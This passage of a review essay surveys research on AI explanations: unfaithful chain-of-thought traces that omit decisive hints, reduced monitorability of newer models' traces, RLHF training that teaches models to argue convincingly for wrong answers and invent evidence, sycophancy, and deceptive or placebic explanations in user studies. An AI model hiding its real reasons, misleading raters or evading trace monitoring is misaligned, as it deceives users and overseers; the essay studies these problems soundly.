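Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how often at least one trace in a batch would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, a batch of 16 contained a mention nearly 90% of the time. They conclude that the single traces had been incomplete, but chance could also produce this result. If each trace has a 10% probability of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 will contain at least one mention 81% of the time, while a user, who normally gets one trace, will see a mention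 only 10% of the time. They object that chance would also have raised the figures for other hints, which hardly moved in the small models. This doesn't rule out chance, because a hint that traces almost never mention would stay near zero in a batch of 16 as well.

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that a hint has through the trace from the influence it has directly. Suppose the model gives the Hohokam a probability of 5% when it has neither the hint nor a trace written under the hint. The researchers then make two changes, one at a time:

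| Question | Trace | Probability of Hohokam (invented figures) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| without the hint | written without the hint | 5% | |
| with the hint | written without the hint | 25% | direct: 20 points |
| without the hint | written with the hint | 45% | through the trace: 40 points |

In the real experiments with the professor hint, the effect through the trace was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't appear to mention the professor. So these traces influenced the answers and were not just added after the answers were settled. The results for larger models were more mixed, and with the metadata hint, traces from one reasoning model made the hinted answer less likely. The language model that sorted the traces caught only 31% of those that mentioned the hint, so some of the traces it classed as not mentioning the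 hint probably did. However, two of the other tests gave the same findings on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Mediation shows that a trace influences the answer, but readers need more than that from an explanation. A trace that falsely links the Hohokam to the temple mounds will score well on mediation because it pushes the model towards the Hohokam. The reader still won't learn from it that the professor's opinion first pushed the model that way.

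The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to record every computation, and they accept that a model may need its trace to solve hard problems. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and they too recommend causal tests. But Barez and colleagues call a trace unfaithful if it omits a cause big enough to change the answer, while Zaman and Srivastava say that such a trace may only be incomplete.

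For many purposes, it doesn't matter what the trace is called. An engineer can use an incomplete trace to look for an arithmetic slip, since the slip may well be on the page. But a rejected loan applicant can't use a trace that doesn't mention postcodes to find out whether hers counted against her, because the trace could omit it even if it affected the decision. On that question, the evidence supports Barez and colleagues, whichever term is used.

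### What users of products see

Researchers who run these tests usually read the raw trace, but users of leading products usually see a summary instead. An important reason can therefore be left out when the model writes the trace or when the trace is summarized. As a hypothetical example, if traces mention a decisive hint 70% of the time and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, users learn of the hint 56% of the time.

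Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for developers to withhold raw traces. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Withholding traces also affects research. The experiments in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) relied mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI did not give access to the traces of its o-series models.

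No developer seems to have published figures on how accurately its summaries reflect the raw traces. Davies and Bearman propose five things developers should report, including how readable and faithful the traces are, but the accuracy of summaries is not among them.

The closest evidence comes from Young's comparison of traces with the answers users see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, but a final answer may be very short, and a letter with a sentence of justification leaves out nearly all the reasoning. A summary is supposed to convey the reasoning, so it may preserve more of it. Even so, the gap shows that what appears in a trace may not reach the user.

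Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Davies and Bearman report that several developers gave raw reasoning traces to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, under agreed terms. They want other qualified evaluators to have similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measurements of faithfulness but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although less of it in its more powerful models.

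Raw traces may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models, and that it could complete many more tasks without producing one. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found the model substantially better than two earlier ones at controlling what its traces contain. This ability could help a model hide its reasoning, but having it doesn't show that the model does so. Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than its past models, though it still judged the traces legible and informative.

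## Explanations designed to persuade, and harm without intent

People can misread an explanation even when it is accurate and nobody meant it to mislead. In an example from Ehsan and Riedl, robots explained their actions to people watching them, and one robot displayed only its Q-values, numbers that estimate the future reward from each available action. These numbers don't show why one action is worth more than another. People with and without a background in AI still trusted them too much, and some took them as a sign of intelligence without being able to interpret them. Ehsan and Riedl count this as an explainability pitfall because the designers had not chosen the numbers to impress anyone.

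A dark pattern is a design intended to lead the user into error. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) takes five kinds of dark pattern from ordinary interface design and invents examples of each for explanations. A navigation app might recommend a route "because it passes by" shops the driver has visited before, which turns the explanation into an advertisement. A website might say that a recommendation rests on "factors such as" age and location, where "such as" keeps the statement true even though it leaves out relationship status. An online shop might withhold its reason for recommending a product until the customer has ordered it.

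A dark pattern differs from a pitfall in the designer's intention, which nobody can see on the screen. Chromik and colleagues point out that if a model has hundreds of inputs, an explanation that lists them all will overwhelm the reader, while one that lists a few will give a skewed picture. They class both as possible dark patterns, but an honest designer also has to decide how many inputs to list.

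### When a trial chooses the explanation

Intention is hardest to judge when a designer keeps whichever explanation does best in trials. Suppose she drafts 20 refusal letters for the Northside bank, five of which mention postcode. She tries each on a few hundred rejected applicants and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals. If people object more to losing a loan over their postcode than over their income, she will probably keep one of the 15 letters that don't mention postcode. She hasn't tried to hide anything and may never have compared the letters with the model, but the letter she keeps omits the real reason for the refusals.

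Goethals and colleagues warn only about companies that knowingly put their own interests first, not about accidents. This designer knows that the letter suits the bank, but not that it misleads the applicant. If a colleague tells her that it omits the deciding factor and she keeps it anyway, the letter becomes a dark pattern. Until then it is a pitfall, although she is negligent because she could easily have checked the letters against the model.

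Asking what the trial measured is more useful than asking what she intended, because the bank can check its records for what was measured. A trial that counts only appeals favors letters that discourage people from appealing, including people whose appeals would have succeeded. The bank could instead consider only letters that accurately describe how the model reached its decision, and choose the one applicants understand best.

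Goethals and colleagues imagine a platform that gives each group of users explanations that fit the group's existing beliefs, because satisfied users keep coming back. Software that optimises for visits could produce the same result without a designer choosing each explanation. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a company could also deliberately use psychological data about its users' biases to build explanations that encourage unwarranted trust.

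### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, worried about a similar kind of selection in research. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. A persuasive explanation can still be honest, as when someone cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it.

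When researchers score explanations by how people respond to them, an explanation that fits readers' mistaken idea of how a model works may score higher than an accurate one. Journals publish the explanations that score well, other researchers copy them, and the field drifts towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. Herman's paper gives arguments for this but no experiment.

One of Herman's two remedies is to bring the reader's expectations into the open by adding a penalty to the formula that selects the explanation:

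C × Σ (y_user − y_expl)²

For each case, y_expl is the prediction that follows from the explanation and y_user is the one the reader expects. C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far readers trust their own judgement over the explanation. With yes-or-no predictions, the sum is the number of cases where the two predictions disagree.

Suppose one explanation disagrees with the model on 8 cases in 100 and with a loan officer's expectations on 30, while another disagrees with the model on 12 and with the officer on 20. The formula adds the number of disagreements with the model to C times the number of disagreements with the officer, and the explanation with the lower total is chosen. When C is 0, the totals are 8 and 12, so the more faithful explanation is chosen. When C is 0.8, the totals are 32 and 28, so the explanation closer to the officer's expectations is chosen. Trials with users can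 also trade faithfulness for agreement with users' expectations, but the formula requires someone to write down a value for C, which an auditor can ask about.

Herman's other remedy has two steps. Developers first build the most faithful explanation they can and test it against the model, without involving users. They then simplify it for a particular audience, and can measure how much accuracy is lost by simplifying.

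### An experiment with routes

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether advice on what people like in an explanation can also be used to deceive them. Social scientists have found that people prefer partial explanations to complete ones, like to hear why one option was chosen over another, care little about probabilities, and expect explanations to be conversational. The researchers built an agent to exploit each of these findings.

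Researchers showed 50 people maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose a route. An agent then recommended a route, and the participants chose again. The recommended route was usually longer, and no agent had a genuine reason to recommend it. The researchers had in mind a shopkeeper who pays for an AI system to send drivers past the shop.

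| Agent | What it offered | Choices changed | Participants who chose to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, truthful text about topography, traffic signals and so on, with no new information | over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with worse routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas relating time, distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |
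| Plain table | The same kind of bad recommendation, with routes ranked by speed and no explanation | 10.7% | not reported |

The contrastive agent didn't need to lie. If the routes took 12, 14, 19 and 22 minutes, it could recommend the 14-minute route by saying that it was five minutes faster than the 19-minute one. The exhaustive agent was also truthful, but a driver who read about traffic signals might reasonably have assumed that the agent had information the map didn't show.

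Masters and colleagues report that the agents persuaded 88% of participants to change their minds. This means that 44 of the 50 changed their choice at least once, not that the agents succeeded 88% of the time. If each person had met each of the four explaining agents once, with independent results, the rates in the table would lead about 77% of people to change at least once. Even four independent encounters at the plain table's rate would lead 36% to do so.

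The result for the plain table suggests that much of the persuasion came from the explanations. But besides leaving out an explanation, the table ranked the routes by speed, which showed people that its own recommendation was slower. Some of the gap between 43% and 10.7% may therefore come from the ranking and not from the missing explanation. The researchers report no trial in which people chose again without advice, so it isn't clear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

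At the end, participants could choose one of the four explaining agents for their car, or none. Only 12% chose none, and 78% picked one of the two most persuasive agents. A company that let customers decide which explanations to keep would therefore have kept the ones that misled them most often. Choosing an agent in a short online study doesn't commit anyone to using it, but companies do collect this sort of preference.

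### Training for approval

Developers of language models run something like the designer's trial on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to get high scores from a reward model, which learns from people's ratings. If the raters can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one, the training favours whatever convinces them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots and one based on judgements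 of this task.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly rose. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. One argument, for example, began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model made up was more believable. The programs became harder to read, but wrong ones could still pass the three to five simple tests that a judge wrote.

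These results may not apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only become more persuasive.

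When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human judging. Wen's team told them the limited information was part of the design, because human raters often lack the full facts too.

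For answers that a rater can check, the criticism is convincing, and Wen's figures probably overstate the effect of normal training. But someone who rates a model's explanation of why it refused a loan usually can't check whether the stated reason caused the refusal. Raters of self-explanations normally lack the relevant information, so its absence isn't a flaw in the experiment.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested this more directly. The prompt included the solutions to problems, which the model was not supposed to use. The solutions improved the model's answers, but its reasoning traces seldom mentioned them, and using a reward model to guide the language model widened this gap. The paper proposes giving the reward model information about what actually influenced the answer, so that it can penalise explanations that don't match. This reduced misleading explanations in controlled settings.

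*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar effects on ordinary answers. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. In a test set about marketplaces, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression).

Raters also tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, according to an analysis of Anthropic's preference data cited in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in the preference data skews the reward model and then changes the language model's behaviour.

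Flattery was one of the weaker strategies in the route experiment, but the agent was complimenting people while recommending a route they hadn't chosen. A chatbot that agrees with its user doesn't have to combine praise with disagreement.

### Self-explanations as a dark pattern

Sarkar argues that presenting a language model's self-explanation as a real explanation is a dark pattern when the user expects a real one. He calls these self-explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. A user who asks why and gets a confident reason may stop thinking about whether the answer is right. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases.

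By Ehsan and Riedl's test, a self-explanation is a dark pattern only if the developer means to mislead. Most developers are probably closer to the designer who keeps the winning letter. They didn't set out to deceive anyone, but they have known for years that self-explanations can be unfaithful, and their products still show them without a warning. The case for calling this a dark pattern gets stronger the longer they leave the warning out.

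Sarkar agrees with the usual reply that a self-explanation can help a user judge an answer even if it reveals nothing about the model. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it. That user can compare the explanation with the formula and test the formula on a few rows. A rejected loan applicant is asking about the model itself and has nothing to compare the explanation with.

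Sarkar proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should reply that it is "incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offer arguments for and against its answer. He cites research in which guiding questions improved people's reading comprehension, and other research in which people reasoned better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions, but neither tested his disclaimer. The disclaimer also might not have helped the lawyers, who asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, not why it had cited it. "Incapable" is too strong as well, since Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations modestly help observers predict a model's other answers.

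### Design remedies

Based on their results, Masters and colleagues recommend that designers present only relevant information, help users make their own comparisons, avoid making the system seem like a friend, and supply the full data behind a decision on demand. The agent with the plain table followed these guidelines and changed far fewer choices than the exhaustive and contrastive agents, but the test can't show which guideline made the difference. They also suggest that systems should, where possible, lay out the information without making a recommendation. That would suit a driver choosing a route, but a bank still has to approve or refuse a loan.

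A company could also follow the guidelines in bad faith. If the bank decides what is relevant, it could leave out postcode. A company that offers full data on demand could make users click through link after link to reach the information they want, which Chromik and colleagues call nested details.

Ehsan and Riedl propose changes in research, design and governance. They want researchers to catalogue pitfalls and designers to aim for explanations that make people think rather than accept. The design proposal would change the outcome of the letter trial, because a designer who counted well-founded appeals as a success would keep a different letter. Ehsan and Riedl have not tested these proposals.

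Goethals and colleagues doubt that companies should choose their own explanation methods where their interests conflict with the user's. They want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation and independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and its settings. Disclosure would make it harder to switch methods from one customer to the next, but a bank could still choose a convenient method at the start and keep using it.

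Researchers usually compare a new explanation with no explanation in trials, but the new one can do better just because it looks like an explanation. Chromik and colleagues recommend also comparing it with a placebo.

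## Empty and random explanations: can users tell?

Psychologists tested placebo explanations between people long before anyone tried them in software. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe an experiment in which a researcher approached 120 people as each was about to use a photocopier in a New York university library, and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more.

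| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| **Large favour** | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to small requests by habit, agreeing if they hear any reason at all, but pay attention when agreeing takes more effort.

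The evidence from this famous experiment is thin. For small favours, 14 out of 15 people agreed instead of 9, a difference of only five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points. The contrast between small and large favours has a standard error of 19 points, so the data can't establish that the size of the favour matters. Gelman also points out that popular accounts leave out the large favours and report that any reason will do. Langer's team claimed less than that, writing in a 1985 reply to a critic that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

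Folkes, a critic of the 1978 study, ran three more experiments at photocopiers, described in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985). In the first, 82 people complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". In the other two, with 42 and 96 people, reasons that the researcher could control, such as not wanting to wait, got less compliance than the original wordings. Neither of these two experiments reproduced the 1978 results. Folkes took this as evidence that people do think about the reasons they hear.

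Selfish reasons differ from empty ones, though. A listener can object to "I don't want to wait", but "I have to make copies" gives him nothing to object to. AI explanations differ in the same way. Users may notice when a heat map highlights the wrong part of a picture, but "the algorithm calculated this" contains no detail that could look wrong to them.

### Empty reasons from an app

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to a diet app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and wanted to avoid it unless skipping it would affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

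One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw placebic explanations, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw how certain the recommendation was.

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
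| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Most worryingly, eight people felt they understood an algorithm they had learned nothing about. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so the "real" explanations weren't faithful to anything either. The experiment compared detailed text with empty text, and people trusted both.

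The result for the salad is weaker than it looks, partly because the groups were so small and partly because the placebic text wasn't entirely empty. The text for the meals said that users would get the best result from the recommended one "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is empty, but the promise of a better result is relevant to whether the mother should put up with salad. The four people who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for her.

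Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, used a purer placebo and got a different result. Their participants were 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended maths exercises. The placebo said only that the site, Wiski, recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The real explanation showed pupils how many attempts they would probably need and how many their peers had needed.

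Real explanations led to a higher combined trust score, which covered the site's competence and honesty among other things, than placebo explanations or no explanation. Placebo explanations did no better than no explanation. The study had 12 or 13 pupils in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate placebo effect, but it showed no sign of the large effect that Eiband and colleagues found.

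People may also be less willing to accept empty reasons from a machine than from a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine. But it also cites research by Pias and colleagues, who found that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier.

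### Random highlights

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) measured both what people reported and what they did. Their 286 participants played a social media administrator who had to find offensive tweets. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same tweets again with a classifier's verdicts shown.

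The study used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The researchers made the 3% classifier by training the 97% classifier's network on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words in each tweet that most influenced the classifier, others saw four words picked at random, and the rest saw no highlights. To check that the real highlights were faithful, the researchers deleted all the words except the highlighted ones and ran the classifier again. With the most accurate classifier, the classification stayed the same for 98% of tweets when they kept the real highlights and for 74% when they kept the random ones.

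The table shows the average score on a trust questionnaire and, of the cases where a person's first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong, the share in which the person switched to the classifier's answer.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Followed into error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | real | 2.7 | 36% |
| | random | 2.7 | 17% |
| | none | 3.0 | 6% |
| **76%** | real | 2.6 | 12% |
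| | random | 2.2 | 13% |
| | none | 2.6 | 11% |
| **3%** | real | 1.9 | 7% |
| | random | 2.0 | 7% |
| | none | 2.0 | 9% |

With the best classifier, people reported equal trust in real and random highlights on the questionnaire, but their behaviour suggests they could tell the two apart. When the highlights were real, they followed the classifier's wrong answers twice as often, and they accepted its corrections of their own mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 19% when the highlights were random.

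With the middling classifier, people who saw random highlights reported less trust and felt they understood the system less well, but they followed its errors about as often as everyone else. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that people detect random highlights in a middling classifier but not in a good one, while one who measured only how often people followed errors would conclude the opposite.

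The behavioural figures are uncertain because the best classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to follow a wrong answer. If the nine groups had about 32 people each, the rates of 36%, 17% and 6% represent roughly eleven, five and two people. The difference between real and random highlights would then have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The larger difference between real highlights and none was statistically significant. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want further research to validate the measure.

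Even if the difference is genuine, it may not mean that anyone noticed the highlights were random. Real highlights probably picked out the offensive-sounding words, which would make a wrong verdict look justified, so people could have found them persuasive without suspecting the random ones. People who saw no highlights reported the most trust in the best classifier but followed its errors least often, while those who saw real highlights followed them most often.

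People did recognise a very inaccurate classifier. Their trust in the worst one stayed at about 2 regardless of the highlights. They also rated it much less predictable than the best one, even though reversing its verdicts would have given the right answer 97% of the time.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, asked participants to review 40 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs with either 95% or 70% accuracy. For some participants, boxes marked telling features such as the animal's eyes, ears or snout. For others, the boxes marked mostly background, such as trees, or nondescript patches of fur. People who saw the meaningless boxes significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they could see whether each label was right.

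Implausible highlights can be faithful. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) notes that even an accurate account of a model can be jarring if it doesn't match human logic. A viewer who judges maps by their plausibility would be right to distrust the X-ray model of Adebayo and colleagues if its map highlighted the hospital tag, but she would also trust a false map that highlighted the bones.

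### Noticing a bad explanation and following it anyway

Someone can recognise that an explanation is worthless and still believe the answer that came with it. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked about 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated AI fact-checker then labelled each claim true or false, and participants rated the claim again. The fact-checker was wrong about five of the ten claims.

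One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a deliberately poor explanation, which might discuss cats when the claim was about people, support the opposite conclusion, or be very vague. A third group saw plausible explanations, even for false verdicts.

When the researchers asked for feedback, 42% of the people given poor explanations complained about the quality of the advice. Yet an average of 60% of that group moved towards the verdict across the ten claims (ranging from 41% to 79%), compared with 58% of those who saw no explanation. People apparently ignored the poor explanations but still relied on the verdict. The poor explanations therefore did little harm of their own here, but noticing them did not protect people against bad advice either.

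How much people said they trusted the fact-checker was again a poor predictor of how far they changed their ratings, as the two correlated only weakly to moderately.

### What people learn from an empty explanation

An empty, or "placebic", explanation may satisfy people but teach them less than a real one. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. In a practice round, an AI assistant recommended a move whenever a player went wrong. It gave either no explanation, a placebic one ("This move is the most advantageous") or an actionable one that players could use again ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Players then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

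The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), which rewards speed and few mistakes. Between practice and test, the average fell from 0.130 to 0.102 with placebic explanations and rose slightly, from 0.126 to 0.129, with actionable ones. For a puzzle solved in two moves, a score of 0.102 corresponds to finishing in about 48 seconds, and 0.129 to about 30 seconds. Players who had received no explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the actionable group.

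Players didn't rate the actionable explanations as more satisfying or more informative. The researchers suggest that most players knew too little chess to recognise a useful explanation. The researchers had also expected players to be more satisfied with any explanation than with none, but they weren't, perhaps because the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. The test results exclude 163 of 371 attempts, mostly because players gave up, took too long or tried one move after another.

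Their follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, is more convincing. Its 189 participants worked on a subject that hardly any of them knew, the best age to claim US Social Security (the state pension). Claiming later brings larger monthly payments, but for fewer years. The placebo explanation shown after each practice case was, for example, that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable version was that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger payments.

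When people later handled cases without help, those who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. The advantage over placebic explanations was statistically significant. The advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus people earned for accuracy but not for the error itself. People were still equally satisfied with the AI assistant after placebic and actionable explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

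Shymanski and colleagues also found that people who did better on the test rated the practice round and the explanations' usefulness higher, but not the assistant itself. Ratings of an explanation's helpfulness may therefore partly measure how well people think they did.

### Data scientists

Technical training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a readable model with built-in charts to examine data with planted faults. For one fault, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 identified this fault. Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names.

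The charts in that exercise were genuine. In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues also showed manipulated charts that made no sense. Participants still leaned towards deploying the model, even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. The more experienced ones did so less. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, despite a tutorial. Some trusted the tools simply because they were publicly available.

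### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | People | Comparison | What people reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Planning meals | 30 | Placebic, real, none | Similar trust in placebic and real, less with none | 4, 4 and 0 of 10 chose the recommended salad |
| Ooge and colleagues | Maths exercises | 37 | Placebic, real, none | More trust with real only | – |
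| Papenmeier and colleagues, best classifier | Finding offensive tweets | 286 across all classifiers | Random, real, no highlights | Equal trust in random and real, most with none | Followed errors 17%, 36% and 6% of the time |
| Nourani and colleagues | Judging a cat and dog classifier | – | Meaningless, meaningful, no highlights | Meaningless highlights lowered estimates of accuracy | – |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | Rating health claims | About 300 | Poor, plausible, none | 42% of those with poor explanations complained of quality | Poor explanations changed ratings about as much as none |
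| Shymanski and colleagues, chess | Learning tactics | 70 in the test analysis | Placebic, actionable, none | No significant difference in satisfaction | Placebic group scored lower than actionable |
| Shymanski and colleagues, pensions | Choosing when to claim | 189 | Placebic, actionable, none | Equal satisfaction with the assistant | Placebic group made larger errors than actionable |
| Kaur and colleagues | Checking a model | 11 observed, 197 surveyed | Genuine and manipulated charts | Leaned towards deployment even with nonsensical charts | 4 of 11 found the altered ages |

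Much of the disagreement probably arises because some flaws were easier to see than others. Nourani and colleagues showed their highlights to test viewers beforehand and revised or dropped any that didn't look clearly good or clearly bad, so the bad highlights their participants saw were obviously bad. Random highlights are harder to spot because some include the right word by chance. If a 14-word tweet contains one offensive word, four randomly highlighted words will include it 29% of the time, so about four tweets in 15 would look properly explained. The middling classifier also made three or four mistakes in 15, and Papenmeier and colleagues think these may have made people wary. A placebic sentence contains nothing false, so readers have to notice that something is missing.

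Expertise helps when it is in the right subject. Anyone can judge whether a box covers a dog's face, but a beginner at chess doesn't know what a good explanation of a move would contain. The participants in the diet study had IT backgrounds and still felt that the placebo explanation had helped them understand the algorithm. Sergeeva and colleagues found that medical or computing knowledge had no effect on how far people followed the advice, but their study included very few experts.

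Higher stakes might make people more careful, as the photocopier experiment suggests, but none of the software experiments in the table varied the stakes. In most of the tasks, participants lost little or nothing if they were wrong. Eiband and colleagues suggested repeating their study with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. A refused loan matters far more than an imaginary lunch, so an applicant would probably notice that "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" gives no reason.

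Satisfaction, trust, reliance and learning can give conflicting results within a single study, so the choice of measure also matters. None of them directly measures whether people can tell a real explanation from an empty or random one. A better test would show the same person both kinds for the same output and ask which one came from the model. In most of these experiments, each person saw only one kind, as a rejected loan applicant would.

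## Whether readers notice flaws in a model's reasoning

Unlike a placebic sentence, a reasoning trace gives readers plenty to check. A trace from a bank's model might state a loan applicant's income, subtract rent and debts, and conclude that the applicant can't afford the repayments. A loan officer can look for mistakes in the trace and try to work out which parts of it led the model to recommend refusal, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. If the trace gives an income of €52,000 as €25,000, an officer who compares it with the application will find the error but still won't know whether the model would have approved the loan with the right figure.

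### Spotting errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well 800 people spot errors. Each person saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, and read one step-by-step explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't morally acceptable. The researchers checked the explanations for errors, then altered one sentence in most of them. They deleted a necessary step (an omission), reversed a claim so that it clashed with the rest (a contradiction), or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description (an invention).

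| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions but well under half of the omissions. An omission puts nothing wrong on the page, so readers can notice it only if they know what should be there. Some readers may also have thought the deleted step too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, in which case some of the missed omissions weren't really failures.

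People who missed an error agreed with the verdict (4.08) and trusted the system (3.12) about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Those who reported the error gave much lower ratings (3.30 and 1.99). Catching an error may lower trust, but people who dislike a verdict may also be quicker to call its reasoning faulty. The study allows a check on this because its scenarios came from a benchmark that labels each behaviour acceptable or unacceptable based on annotators' opinions, and half of the verdicts went against the label.

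| Readers who reported an error | Verdict matches the label | Verdict goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

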